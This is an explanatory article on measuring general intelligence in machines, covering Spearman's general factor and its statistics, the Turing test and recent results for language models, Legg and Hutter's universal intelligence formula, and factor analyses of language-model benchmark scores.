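# Measuring general intelligence in machines and the structure of AI abilities

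## What a general factor is and how it is found

Researchers who study general intelligence in machines study how well AI systems perform across many kinds of task, and whether a single number can summarize the result. Most of the data comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. If the systems that do well on school mathematics also do well on law questions and programming, a single score for "general capability" loses little information. But a single score leaves out most of what a user would want to know about a system with a jagged profile, meaning one whose abilities are far more uneven than is usual in people.

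Psychologists have studied general intelligence in people for more than a century, and AI researchers have borrowed their methods and much of their vocabulary. The main idea they borrowed is the general factor, a single dimension that accounts for most of the correlation between scores on different tests across the people or systems tested.

### Spearman's tests

In *General Intelligence* (1904), the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported results from 123 people, most of them pupils at a village school in Berkshire or a preparatory school that trained boys for Harrow. He measured how small a difference in pitch, shade or weight they could detect. He compared these sensory scores with school ranks in subjects such as classics and mathematics, teachers' opinions of who was bright and, in the village, the oldest girl's opinion of which of her schoolmates had common sense.

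He then worked out how far the rankings agreed. His measure was the correlation, written r, a number between −1 and 1. For two tests, take each person's distance from the middle score on both (x and y), multiply the two distances, add the products over everyone, and divide by the square root of Σx² times Σy². The result is positive when people who do well on one test tend to do well on the other. At 1 the two orders coincide, and at 0 a person's place on one test is no help in guessing the place on the other. For the preparatory school Spearman printed these figures:

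| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch discrimination | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Musical talent | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

All fifteen correlations are positive, with an average of 0.61. Psychologists call this pattern a positive manifold. Some of the correlations are surprising given everyday ideas about talent. For example, a boy's ability to tell two notes apart correlated more strongly with his rank in classics (0.66) than with his musical talent (0.40).

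This was thin evidence by later standards. The pitch correlations come from the 22 boys who were taking music lessons, and in a sample that small, a measured correlation of 0.6 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.8. But the pattern has held up. De la Fuente, Davies and colleagues treat it as known since 1904 and started from it in a genetic study of seven cognitive tests, with between 11,263 and 331,679 people per test. They found that one shared genetic factor accounted for an average of 58% of the genetic variance in the tests, though the figure varied widely from test to test.

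Spearman explained his table by supposing that every intellectual activity is "saturated", to varying degrees, with one common function, and that whatever remains is specific to that activity. The degree of saturation is now called a loading. It measures how strongly a test's scores are tied to a factor, and is usually a number between 0 and 1.

### Calculating the first component

Principal component analysis is the quickest way to get something like a general factor from a table of correlations. The method first rescales each of n tests so that its scores have a variance of 1 (variance measures spread as the average squared distance from the mean). The total variance of the tests is then n. Next, the method finds the weighted sum of the test scores that varies most across people, with the squares of the weights required to add up to 1. Without a limit of this kind, larger weights could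 increase the variance indefinitely. This weighted sum is the first principal component, and its variance is the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, which is the full square table of correlations with 1s down the diagonal.

When every pair of tests correlates at the same r, the answer needs only arithmetic. Take four tests. No test differs from any other, so the weights are equal, and for their squares to add up to 1 each weight must be ½. The variance of the weighted sum is the total of all sixteen entries in the table, each multiplied by ½ × ½. Four of the entries are 1 and twelve are r, so the variance is (4 + 12r)/4, or 1 + 3r. For n tests the same steps give

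first eigenvalue = 1 + (n − 1)r

and each of the other n − 1 components has a variance of 1 − r. *The Double-Constant Matrix, Centering Matrix and Equicorrelation Matrix* (2021) states both values, and *Graph of Graphs* (2023) gives a short derivation. At r = 0.5 the first component of four tests takes 2.5 of the 4 units of variance, or 62.5%. At r = 0.8 it takes 3.4, or 85%.

Even when four tests have nothing in common (r = 0), the first component accounts for 25% of the variance. Its share is r + (1 − r)/n, where n is the number of tests. At r = 0.5, the second term adds 12.5 percentage points with four tests but only half a point with a hundred. The same correlations therefore produce a higher percentage in a short battery than in a long one, so the percentage means little unless the number of tests is known.

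Real correlations differ from pair to pair, and a computer finds the weights. For Spearman's six measures, the first eigenvalue is about 4.1 out of 6, or 68% of the variance.

If every correlation in the table is positive, the first component must give every test a positive weight, by the Perron–Frobenius theorem. This holds for any set of quantities; *Covariance Matrix Estimation for Positively Correlated Assets* (2025) applies the theorem to share prices. So once a researcher has reported a positive manifold, finding that all tests load positively on the first component adds no information. The size of the component is informative, and so is any structure that remains after removing it.

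### Factors, components and how many to keep

Factor analysis with a single factor models a person's score on a test as the test's loading multiplied by the person's standing on the factor, plus a remainder specific to that test. The remainder covers both measurement error and any skill that no other test in the set draws on. Under this model, the correlation between two tests should equal the product of their loadings, so the analyst looks for the loadings whose products come closest to the observed correlations.

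Principal component analysis has no such remainder. It summarises all the variance, including the part peculiar to each test, and so its figures run higher. With four tests at r = 0.5, the factor model gives each test a loading of √0.5, about 0.71, and the factor accounts for 50% of the variance, where the first component took 62.5%. At r = 0 the factor accounts for nothing, as one would wish. On Spearman's data the two methods compare as follows:

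| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First principal component | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 68% |
| Single common factor | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 63% |

The factor model fits well here. The loadings for classics and English multiply to 0.77, close to the observed correlation of 0.78. The largest error is for French and pitch, where the loadings multiply to 0.59 and the observed correlation is 0.65.

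Many writers use the first component as a stand-in for the general factor, and this often does little harm. *Factors of mental and physical abilities* (dynomight, 2021), an introductory blog post, uses it this way. The commenter Radford Neal objected that the shortcut is sound only if every test has the same amount of noise, which there is no reason to expect. Another commenter added that factor analysis can only estimate a person's standing on the factor, because the remainders never cancel completely.

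One factor may not be enough, so the analyst needs a rule for how many to keep. The usual rule today is parallel analysis, which the American psychologist John Horn proposed in 1965. Even if tests are unrelated, a small sample will show some correlations between them by chance, and the first few eigenvalues will be above 1. So the analyst generates many sets of random numbers with as many cases and tests as the real data, computes their eigenvalues, and keeps only the real factors whose eigenvalues exceed the random ones of the same rank. By this rule, Spearman's table has one factor. The first eigenvalue is 4.1, and the remaining five add up to only 1.9. None of those five exceeds about 0.7, which is less than random data would produce for the second eigenvalue.

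When a second or third factor remains, it is often a group factor, which a cluster of similar tests share in addition to the general factor. Spearman found an example in Latin and French exercises. The two Latin exercises, translation and grammar, correlated at 0.66, and the two French ones, prose and dictation, at 0.71. The average correlation across the languages was 0.59. If a single common function had produced all these correlations, dividing 0.59 by √(0.66 × 0.71) would have given 1, but it gave 0.86. Squaring that gives 74%, and Spearman concluded that the other 26% of what each pair had in common was specific to that pair. He regarded such cases as exceptions that occur only among very similar activities, but later psychologists found far more of them than he expected.

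A good fit does not show what causes the correlations. Dynomight compared batteries of physical tests with mental ones, and among 283 male college students in Michigan, most of the physical tests correlated positively with each other and none correlated negatively. We can fairly call some of those students fitter than others without assuming that a single organ is responsible for both hand grip and pull-ups. Psychologists have proposed mechanisms, including Godfrey Thomson's sampling theory and the later theory of mutualism, that would produce a positive manifold without a single underlying ability.

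### The human figures and the CHC map

Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, put the average correlation between human ability tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor's share of the variance at 35 to 50%. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, give the same average correlation and a share of 40 to 50%. These shares are consistent with the formula, by which a common factor should account for a little under half the variance in a long battery with an average r of 0.47. Half or more of the variation in human scores therefore lies outside the general factor, in group factors and single tests. Researchers compare results for AI systems with these human figures.

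The most widely used classification of those narrower abilities is the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. According to *Giftedness*, a 2026 review, Carroll's 1993 version has three layers, with more than 70 narrow abilities at the bottom, eight broad ones above them and general intelligence at the top; later revisions list 16 or 17 broad abilities. Gignac and Szodorai report that the broad abilities correlate with one another at around 0.60 to 0.65, which is higher than the correlations between single tests.

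Two of the broad abilities matter most in discussions of machines. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on learned knowledge. Its standard test is Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the test-taker works out the rule behind a grid of shapes and picks the missing piece. Crystallised knowledge is learned facts and skills, usually measured with a vocabulary test. In people the two tend to go together, so someone with high fluid intelligence usually knows more words too.

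Horn and Carroll disagreed about the general factor, although their theories are grouped under the name Cattell-Horn-Carroll. McGrew (2023), in *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, recalls that the test author Richard Woodcock brokered the label in 1999 for practical reasons, while two test batteries were under development, and that both men came to regret what it implied. Horn rejected the general factor as a statistical abstraction. Carroll thought it might reflect something biological that affects the speed and efficiency of thought, but granted that it could be a "mathematical artifact". McGrew, who worked with both, asks his colleagues to distinguish psychometric g, the factor that comes out of the analysis, from theoretical g, whatever mechanism in the brain might produce it. Psychometric g is easy to compute, but nobody has yet identified such a mechanism.

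Psychologists who accept a general factor model it in more than one way. In a higher-order model, it influences test scores indirectly, through broad abilities. In a bifactor model, it influences every test score directly, alongside group factors that are uncorrelated with it. Gignac and Szodorai find no comprehensive evidence for preferring either model, and they note that some researchers use no general factor and instead describe a network of narrow abilities that influence one another.

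### Differences in a population, and levels of ability

Every step of the calculation uses differences between test-takers. The scores of one person, or of a thousand identical copies of one AI system, yield no correlation and therefore no general factor. A single system can score 90 on one benchmark and 40 on another, but its standing on a general factor exists only relative to a population of models, the set of systems whose scores enter the analysis. A different set may give a different factor. Spearman found that correlations between subjects were smaller and less regular in marks from Columbia University than in his table. He attributed this to the population, since university students choose their subjects and divide their effort as they see fit, so their marks no longer show how abilities are related in people who study everything.

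A correlation across people does not show that a gain in one ability will spread to others. Gignac and Szodorai describe a college student who practised repeating strings of digits for about 600 hours and reached 106 digits, while a typical adult manages seven. In other research, training on digits did not even improve memory for letters. They also report an experiment in which 101 people took nine cognitive tests on 100 occasions over six months. Each person's scores on the different tests tended to rise and fall together from day to day, but these correlations were weaker than those across people.

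The general factor is also separate from the level of ability. Adding 30 points to everyone's score on every test leaves all the correlations unchanged. A strong general factor could therefore appear in a group of weak systems and be absent from a group of very strong ones. Gignac and Szodorai point out that general factors appear at all levels of human ability, and that researchers have found them in dogs, deer and orangutans. In computing, artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually refers to a level of ability, most often human level, or to a list of things a system can do.

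They conclude from this that computer scientists have been using the word wrongly, and that AGI ought to mean the variance that AI systems' scores share across many different tasks. Both fields would then use the word in the same way, but engineers would have no word for what they mostly want to know, which is how much a particular system can do. They can't learn that from correlations among a set of systems. Ilić and Gignac chose a more cautious term, artificial general ability (AGA), when they looked for a general factor in language models, partly because they thought it undecided whether the models' scores reflect intelligence or learned achievement.

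## From Turing's test to universal intelligence: early measures of machine intelligence

Identifying a general factor requires a population of test-takers, and for most of the history of AI there were too few comparable systems. Early proposals for measuring machine intelligence therefore judged one machine at a time. The best known compares the machine with a person, others use test questions written for people, and the most ambitious defines intelligence with a formula.

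### The imitation game

The British mathematician Alan Turing based the test he proposed in 1950 on a parlour game in which a man and a woman, both out of sight, answer an interrogator's questions in writing. The man pretends to be the woman, and the interrogator has to work out who is who. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, point out that the often-quoted pass mark comes from Turing's separate prediction that by about 2000 an interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. According to *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025), Turing used several variants of the game to illustrate an argument about digital computers and had no single exam in mind.

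In the version of Turing's test that researchers now treat as standard, a person and a machine both claim to a judge to be the human. The machine either passes or fails, with no score for partial progress. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that some human behaviour is unintelligent and some intelligent behaviour is unlike a human's. A machine that can do long sums instantly therefore has to hide the fact. People can fail too. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, mention a person whom judges took for a machine, because one of them thought no human could know so much about Shakespeare.

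For decades no program came close to passing. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego released an experiment in which one did, and the full version appeared the next year. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, recruited 126 psychology students and 158 online workers. Each interrogator had a split screen, with a person on one side and an AI system on the other, and up to five minutes to question both before choosing the human. As a check that interrogators were paying attention, some games used ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. Some language models also received a "persona" prompt, which told them to write like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Over 1,023 games, interrogators picked the AI system as the human at these rates:

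| AI system | Students | Online workers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B, with persona | 45% | 65% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B, no persona | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% |

With the persona, interrogators took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time overall, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Without the persona, they did so 36% of the time. Even that would have been enough for Turing's prediction, since interrogators were right only 64% of the time.

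The same table is good evidence that the test does not track general ability. A page of instructions about slang doubled GPT-4.5's win rate but did not improve its knowledge of mathematics or law. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, though it is far more capable by other measures. Interrogators also made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs that a witness was human. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures humanlikeness, or more exactly how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human. They do not think superficial tricks explain the whole result, because a model that wins most of its games has to seem more human than most of the people it competes with.

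Longer conversations did not change the outcome much. Jones and Bergen ran 396 more games of 15 minutes each, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. With the same persona prompt, GPT-5 won 59% of its games and LLaMA 56%, while ELIZA fell to 17%.

In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026), an independent team, then ran the test in Finnish, expecting the model to do worse in a language with less training data. They had ChatGPT 5.2 write its own role prompt, which reduces doubt about whether its performance should be credited to a human prompt writer. In 36 games, the judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. That is too few games to rule out judges who are right two times in three. Judges cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer 23 times, and were correct in only two of those cases. Segersven and Henttonen conclude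 that the test shows whether a system can pass as a member of a particular social world. In an earlier test among rock climbers, a model used the right slang and got the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear.

Wellyanto and colleagues have since made Turing's game harder by asking the machine to imitate a particular person to that person's friends. Their system drew on ten years of one author's messages. Interrogators preferred the system to a friend imitating the author in 7 of 10 rounds, and preferred the real author to the system in 13 of 20, but neither result differs reliably from chance.

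### Programs that answer human test questions

An obvious alternative to conversation is an intelligence test. In the 1960s Thomas Evans, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote a program called ANALOGY to solve geometric puzzles from aptitude tests. The puzzles took the form "figure A is to figure B as figure C is to which of these five figures?" The program broke each drawing into parts and listed relations between them, such as "inside" or "above". It looked for a rule that turned A into B, then checked how much it had to loosen the rule to turn C into each possible answer. It chose the answer that needed the least loosening.

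Selmer Bringsjord and Bettina Schimanski turned this kind of work into a programme called "psychometric AI" in 2003. Their definition, which Legg and Hutter quote, equates intelligence with doing very well on "all established, validated tests" that psychologists use on people. They later added tests of creativity and mechanical ability. They aimed to build robots that could take Raven's matrices and the Wechsler scales, a standard IQ battery.

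But a test score means something different when a program earns it. Psychologists can infer a person's wider abilities from a matrix puzzle because people who solve such puzzles also tend to do well on other tests. That correlation need not hold for programs. ANALOGY could solve its puzzles and do nothing else, so its score was evidence only of its skill at geometric analogies. Legg and Hutter object that IQ tests rely on a hidden assumption that the test-taker is not a bundle of special-purpose routines for common IQ questions. They cite a program from 2003 that earned a respectable IQ score and would have been next to useless at anything else. The same doubt applies to the IQ tests that researchers now give to language models.

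Bringsjord and Schimanski's requirement that a program pass all the tests is a partial answer, since it rules out programs that can do only one thing. But a program with enough specialized routines could still pass a fixed list of tests. If the list keeps growing to prevent this, someone has to decide which tests belong on it, which was the original problem.

The Spanish computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo tried to find a more principled way to choose test questions. His C-test, from around 2000, uses letter series like those in IQ tests, but it grades each item by the complexity of the rule behind it, counting both the length of the shortest program for the series and the program's running time. The series a, d, g, j has complexity 9 (the next letter is m). The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x, which interleaves two patterns, has complexity 12 (the next letter is g). An item's difficulty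 therefore no longer depends on how people perform on it. The items are still passive, because the test-taker predicts a letter and never has to act on anything.

### A formula for intelligence

Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter wanted a definition that covered action as well as prediction and applied to any system. They also wanted an absolute scale, because an IQ score measures a person relative to other people, and they saw no stable group of machines to use for the same comparison. They drew on a survey of earlier definitions to define intelligence as a measure of an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

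*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-authored, traces the term artificial general intelligence to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that rival or surpass the human brain. Legg, who did not know of Gubrud's paper, coined the term again in 2001 as the title for a book by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel.

Legg and Hutter's formula for the universal intelligence of an agent π is

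Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

An agent π is anything that looks at the history so far and chooses an action. An environment μ responds to each action with an observation and a numerical reward. Chess and guessing coin tosses for money both fit this scheme. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards can never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the weight 2^(−K), so simpler environments count more.

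The weights are meant to reward the use of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Legg and Hutter observe that IQ tests already do this. The expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial also fits those numbers and gives 58 next.

A simple example with three environments and invented numbers shows how the sum works. In the first environment, pressing the left of two buttons always earns a reward. In the second, the agent earns a reward whenever it switches buttons. The third is chess. The example compares a simple learner that works out which actions earn rewards with a chess program that is almost helpless in the other two environments.

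| Environment | K (bits) | Weight | Learner's reward | Chess program's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left button pays | 2 | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Switching pays | 4 | 1/16 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Chess | 10 | 1/1024 | 0 | 1.0 |

The learner scores 0.225 + 0.05 + 0 = 0.275. The chess program scores 0.025 + 0.006 + 0.001, or about 0.032. Perfect chess adds only 0.001, and in reality it would add far less, because describing chess would take a much longer program. Legg and Hutter accept this consequence and rank the chess computer Deep Blue below a very basic learner. The formula also gives every agent a single score, however uneven its abilities. That score is a weighted average, so it is not evidence that abilities go together.

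Critics have objected to the weights on two grounds. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet those at or below 100 bits almost completely determine the score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the definition's breadth but argues that Occam's razor does not justify these particular weights.

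### Computability and the reference machine

Nobody can calculate Υ, because no program can find K for every environment. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition need not be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity, so in practice they run a finite set of checks. If they defined randomness by those checks, someone could build a regular sequence that passed them all. This is a fair defence of the definition, but it leaves open whether any practical test would approximate it.

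The second objection is more damaging. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language or, in theoretical terms, on the reference machine, a universal computer that runs the programs. Suppose a different machine has chess nearly built in, so that chess takes 2 bits, the left-button environment 8 and the switching environment 10. The learner's score drops to about 0.004 and the chess program's rises to 0.25, which reverses their ranking even though neither agent has changed.

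A theorem limits this effect. Any universal machine can simulate any other, so changing machines alters K by at most a fixed number of bits. In sequence prediction, the number of wrong predictions also changes by at most a constant, according to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016). But a difference of only 8 bits in K changes a weight by a factor of 256. An agent that acts on a bad initial assumption may also never explore enough to discover its mistake, whereas a predictor receives the same data regardless of its predictions.

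*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed how bad the problem can get, using AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter designed to choose the best action given the weights 2^(−K). AIXI therefore has the highest possible Υ on its own reference machine, but on a suitably chosen different machine it scores as close to the minimum as one likes. Any computable policy, however stupid, can score as close to the maximum as one likes on a machine whose shortest programs describe a world that rewards the agent for following exactly that policy and stops rewarding it if it deviates.

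Legg and Hutter recognized this difficulty in 2007. They proposed using only simple reference machines, and expected the choice among these to matter little for highly intelligent agents. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, add that AIXI would do well on any machine if it could train on sample environments before the test. They concede that the choice matters for more limited agents, including all real ones. Attempts to single out a natural machine have so far needed another machine to judge naturalness by. The measure is therefore universal in the agents and tasks it covers, but still depends on someone's choice of what counts as simple.

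### From the formula to a test

Legg and Veness built a working approximation by generating random programs in a language with only eight symbols and using each program as an environment. Each extra bit of length halves a program's chance of being generated, so they did not need to calculate weights. They discarded programs that ran for too long. They flipped the sign of the rewards at random, so an agent that acts at random scores zero on average.

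Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe had published a related design in 2010, which they called an "anytime" test and meant for people, animals and machines. *An architecture for the evaluation of intelligent systems* (2011), a student project from the same research programme, explains that the name refers to how the test should estimate the subject's level quickly and improve the estimate the longer it runs. To do this, the test moves to more complex environments when the subject does well and to simpler ones when it does badly.

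In *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011), Javier Insa Cabrera, a student of Hernández-Orallo's in Valencia, used a prototype test to give the same kind of tasks to people and to Q-learning. Q-learning is a standard algorithm that keeps a table of the expected reward for each action in each situation and updates it after every step. One of his stated aims was to check that the difference in scores matched the real difference in intelligence. It did not, because the algorithm scored close to the people even though it could not have held a conversation or read a sentence.

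Legg and Hutter had allowed for such a result four years earlier. They wondered whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms, given how much of the brain is specialised for human senses. The prototype may therefore have measured people accurately, but it is at least as likely that small, randomly generated environments leave out most of what people are good at. Insa Cabrera's suggested improvements included matching complexity to ability more closely and using environments in which the subject has to deal with other agents.

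## Factor analyses of language model scores: 591 open models and the studies that followed

By 2024 researchers no longer had a shortage of models to study. Hugging Face, a company that hosts downloadable AI models, had scored thousands of language models on the same benchmarks for its public Open LLM Leaderboard. On 8 March 2024 Ilić and Gignac collected the results for 3,862 models and looked for a general factor in the scores.

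### The sample and the twelve tests

Many of the 3,862 models were slight variations on others. Anyone can train an open model a little further, or average its parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) with another model's, and upload the result under a new name. Ilić and Gignac first used a clustering program to remove nearly redundant models, which left 2,680. They then dropped 264 that had disappeared from the site within three months, and one whose name differed from another's only in capitalization.

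They drew two stricter samples from the remaining 2,415 models. For the first, they judged by eye which models were distinct, using names and sizes, and kept 1,599. For the second, a program counted the single-character edits needed to turn one name into another, and two models counted as too similar if they had the same number of parameters and names within 20 edits of each other. The main results come from the 591 models this left. The two larger samples gave very similar results.

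The twelve tests each represented one of four broad abilities from the CHC classification:

| CHC ability | Tests |
|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning | HellaSwag (pick the likeliest continuation of a scene); GSM8K (school word problems); elementary mathematics questions that call for reasoning |
| Domain knowledge | Law and ethics; health; miscellaneous facts |
| Reading and writing | European history passages; US history passages; WinoGrande (decide which noun fills a gap) |
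| Quantitative knowledge | Algebra and statistics; elementary mathematics; high-school mathematics |

Nine of the twelve tests come from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. All 66 correlations between the tests were positive. They ranged from 0.35 to 0.99 and averaged 0.73, well above the average of 0.45 to 0.50 usually found in people.

### The model that failed and the one that fitted

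Ilić and Gignac began with a higher-order model, with a general factor above the four abilities. They abandoned it because the estimated variances for two of the abilities were negative, which is impossible. Parallel analysis then suggested a single factor, but neither a one-factor nor a two-factor model reproduced the correlations well enough.

The version that worked was a bifactor model, in which the knowledge and reading tests shared a second factor besides the general one. It also needed links between three pairs of tests that were too alike, such as the two history tests, which correlated at 0.97. The model's CFI, a common index of fit, was 0.984, above the acceptable level of 0.95. Its RMSEA, another index of fit, was 0.089, slightly worse than the researchers' limit of 0.08. The researchers arrived at this model after seeing the data, so it needed confirmation on other data.

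Loadings on the general factor averaged 0.81, and the factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance. The algebra and statistics test had the highest loading, at 0.96. Fluid reasoning and mathematics did not form separate factors. For twelve tests with an average correlation of 0.73, the first principal component would explain about 75% of the variance. The bifactor model's 65.6% is lower because its second factor accounts for part of the variance shared by the knowledge and reading tests.

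Part of the gap between models and people comes from better measurement. The tests had a median of about 300 questions, and a model does not get tired or distracted, so its scores contain little random error. But the six shortest tests, with around 50 questions or fewer, still correlated at 0.63 on average. The narrow choice of tests also contributes to the gap, since none was spatial. But even the verbal subtests of the Wechsler scales correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60 in people.

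Larger models tended to score higher on the general factor, with a correlation of 0.54 between score and parameter count among 577 models. Scores rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters, levelled off between 10 and 20 billion, and climbed slowly from 30 to 80 billion. The knowledge and reading factor had almost no linear relation to size (a correlation of 0.11). The next section covers whether size explains the general factor.

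### Ability or achievement

Ilić and Gignac preferred the word "ability" partly because there were no spatial tests and partly because they were unsure whether the scores reflect intelligence or achievement. An intelligence test is supposed to present new problems, while an achievement test measures what someone has learned. If a model has read thousands of school exercises, a high score on GSM8K may reflect achievement.

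Ilić and Gignac discuss a challenge that the psychologist Douglas Detterman issued in 2011, after IBM's Watson program had beaten two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Detterman proposed giving a computer a new set of IQ tests written by experts. The computer's designers could supply data and algorithms to suit the tests at the first level of the challenge, but not at the second. Ilić and Gignac think current models may partly meet the second level's condition, because developers know they should not train on the benchmarks, but they leave the question open. Correlations alone could not settle it, because models that differed only in how much they had memorised, across all subjects, would also produce a positive manifold.

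### Three factors in 29 models

A year earlier Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, had come to a different answer. They used scores from HELM, a benchmark collection from Stanford University, for 29 models from OpenAI, Cohere, Anthropic and other developers. They kept 27 of its 34 tasks. The average correlation was 0.56, and the Hull method, which weighs a model's fit against its complexity, favoured three factors:

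| Factor | Share of variance | Typical tasks | Correlation with model size (log) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | 33% | Summarizing news, answering questions about a passage | 0.70 |
| Language modelling | 31% | Predicting the next word in ordinary text | 0.49 |
| Reasoning | 17% | Mathematics, finding patterns in symbols | 0.51 |

Instruction tuning, which is extra training in following users' requests, correlated with better reasoning (0.44) and worse language modelling (−0.50). If the tuning caused both differences, it improved one ability and weakened the other, which an average score would not show.

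The three-factor model fitted poorly, with a CFI of 0.70, which Burnell and colleagues had expected with so few language models. They repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method better suited to small samples and found much the same groups of tasks. But both analyses depend on three unusual language models, and the factors might have looked quite different without them. Two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, have reasoning scores above 3, while no other model exceeds 1.04. Those two account for almost 80% of the variance in reasoning scores. The third, a small OpenAI model, has a language modelling score of −4 and accounts for more than half the variance in those scores.

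The choice of tests explains part of the disagreement. Four of the HELM tasks measured language modelling directly. The leaderboard tests included nothing similar, so Ilić and Gignac could not have found a language modelling factor.

Burnell and colleagues did not include a general factor in their model, but they let its three factors correlate, and the correlations were 0.51, 0.43 and 0.22. A general factor above them would reproduce all three correlations if its loadings were about 1.0 on comprehension, 0.51 on reasoning and 0.43 on language modelling. Comprehension would then be almost the same as general ability. With only 29 language models, the correlations are very uncertain (the lowest could be anywhere from −0.14 to 0.53), so this shows only that a model with three correlated factors and a model with a general factor can describe the same data.

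### Rotation and the rules for stopping

Even when two analysts agree on the number of factors, they can describe them differently. Suppose four tests fall into two pairs, with correlations of 0.8 within a pair and 0.5 between pairs. Two sets of loadings fit equally well:

| | General factor | Contrast factor | Skill A | Skill B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests 1 and 2 | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.30 |
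| Tests 3 and 4 | 0.81 | −0.39 | 0.30 | 0.84 |

The correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings on each factor, added up across the factors. For tests 1 and 3, this is 0.81 × 0.81 − 0.39 × 0.39 in the first description, which has a strong general factor, and 2 × 0.84 × 0.30 in the second, which has two separate skills. Both come to 0.5. Analysts call the change from one description to the other a rotation, and nobody can tell from the test scores which description is right.

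In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) tested 60 models on 44 tasks and extracted eight uncorrelated factors, which they treated as separate skills. Two language models helped them choose names for the factors, such as "Domain QA" and "Grad-level reasoning". Because they assumed that the skills were uncorrelated, their analysis could not produce a general factor above the eight.

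The count of eight factors is also uncertain. Maimon and colleagues kept factors with eigenvalues above 1 until they had covered 85% of the variance. With 60 models and 44 tasks, random scores would produce well over a dozen eigenvalues above 1. However, the factors changed little when the team left out 30% of the models or any single task. Some factors are weak. For example, the highest loading on the instruction-following factor is only 0.33.

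Maimon and colleagues also compared their scores with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. For the 13 models on both lists, the average of the eight skills correlated with the Arena ranking at 0.73. A plain average of task scores had a higher correlation, about 0.86. The eight skills may still help someone choose a model for a particular job, which is one of the uses the researchers propose.

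Holm, Hansen and Nielsen (2024), in *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models*, applied the same procedure to five leaderboards, each with between 83 and 2,859 models. Parallel analysis gave one factor for their own Danish benchmark and two for each of the others. The eigenvalue rule gave one factor for three leaderboards and two factors for the other two. The first factor's share ranged from 77% to 97%. On the Danish benchmark it was 93%, but the first principal component of the same scores accounted for 75%, probably because the first figure is a share of the variance the tests have in common and the second is a share of all the variance.

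An analyst's purpose also affects how many components they keep. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Ruan and colleagues in which the first component explained about 80% of the variance in seven benchmarks across 77 models. Ruan and colleagues still kept three components, because three best predicted performance on other tasks.

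### Newer benchmarks and the noise in leaderboards

The 2024 result might have held only for small open models and benchmarks that are now old. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, used scores from the independent tester Artificial Analysis for 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis indicated one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. Haznitrama and colleagues concluded that many current benchmarks measure much the same thing, and used this to argue for the cognitive tests they had adapted from neuropsychology.

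Creative tasks gave a similar result. *AGC-Bench* (July 2026) covers six domains of creativity and reports that a single factor accounts for 81.5% of the variance across 83 models. Some of that percentage is due to the short battery, which has only six scores per model.

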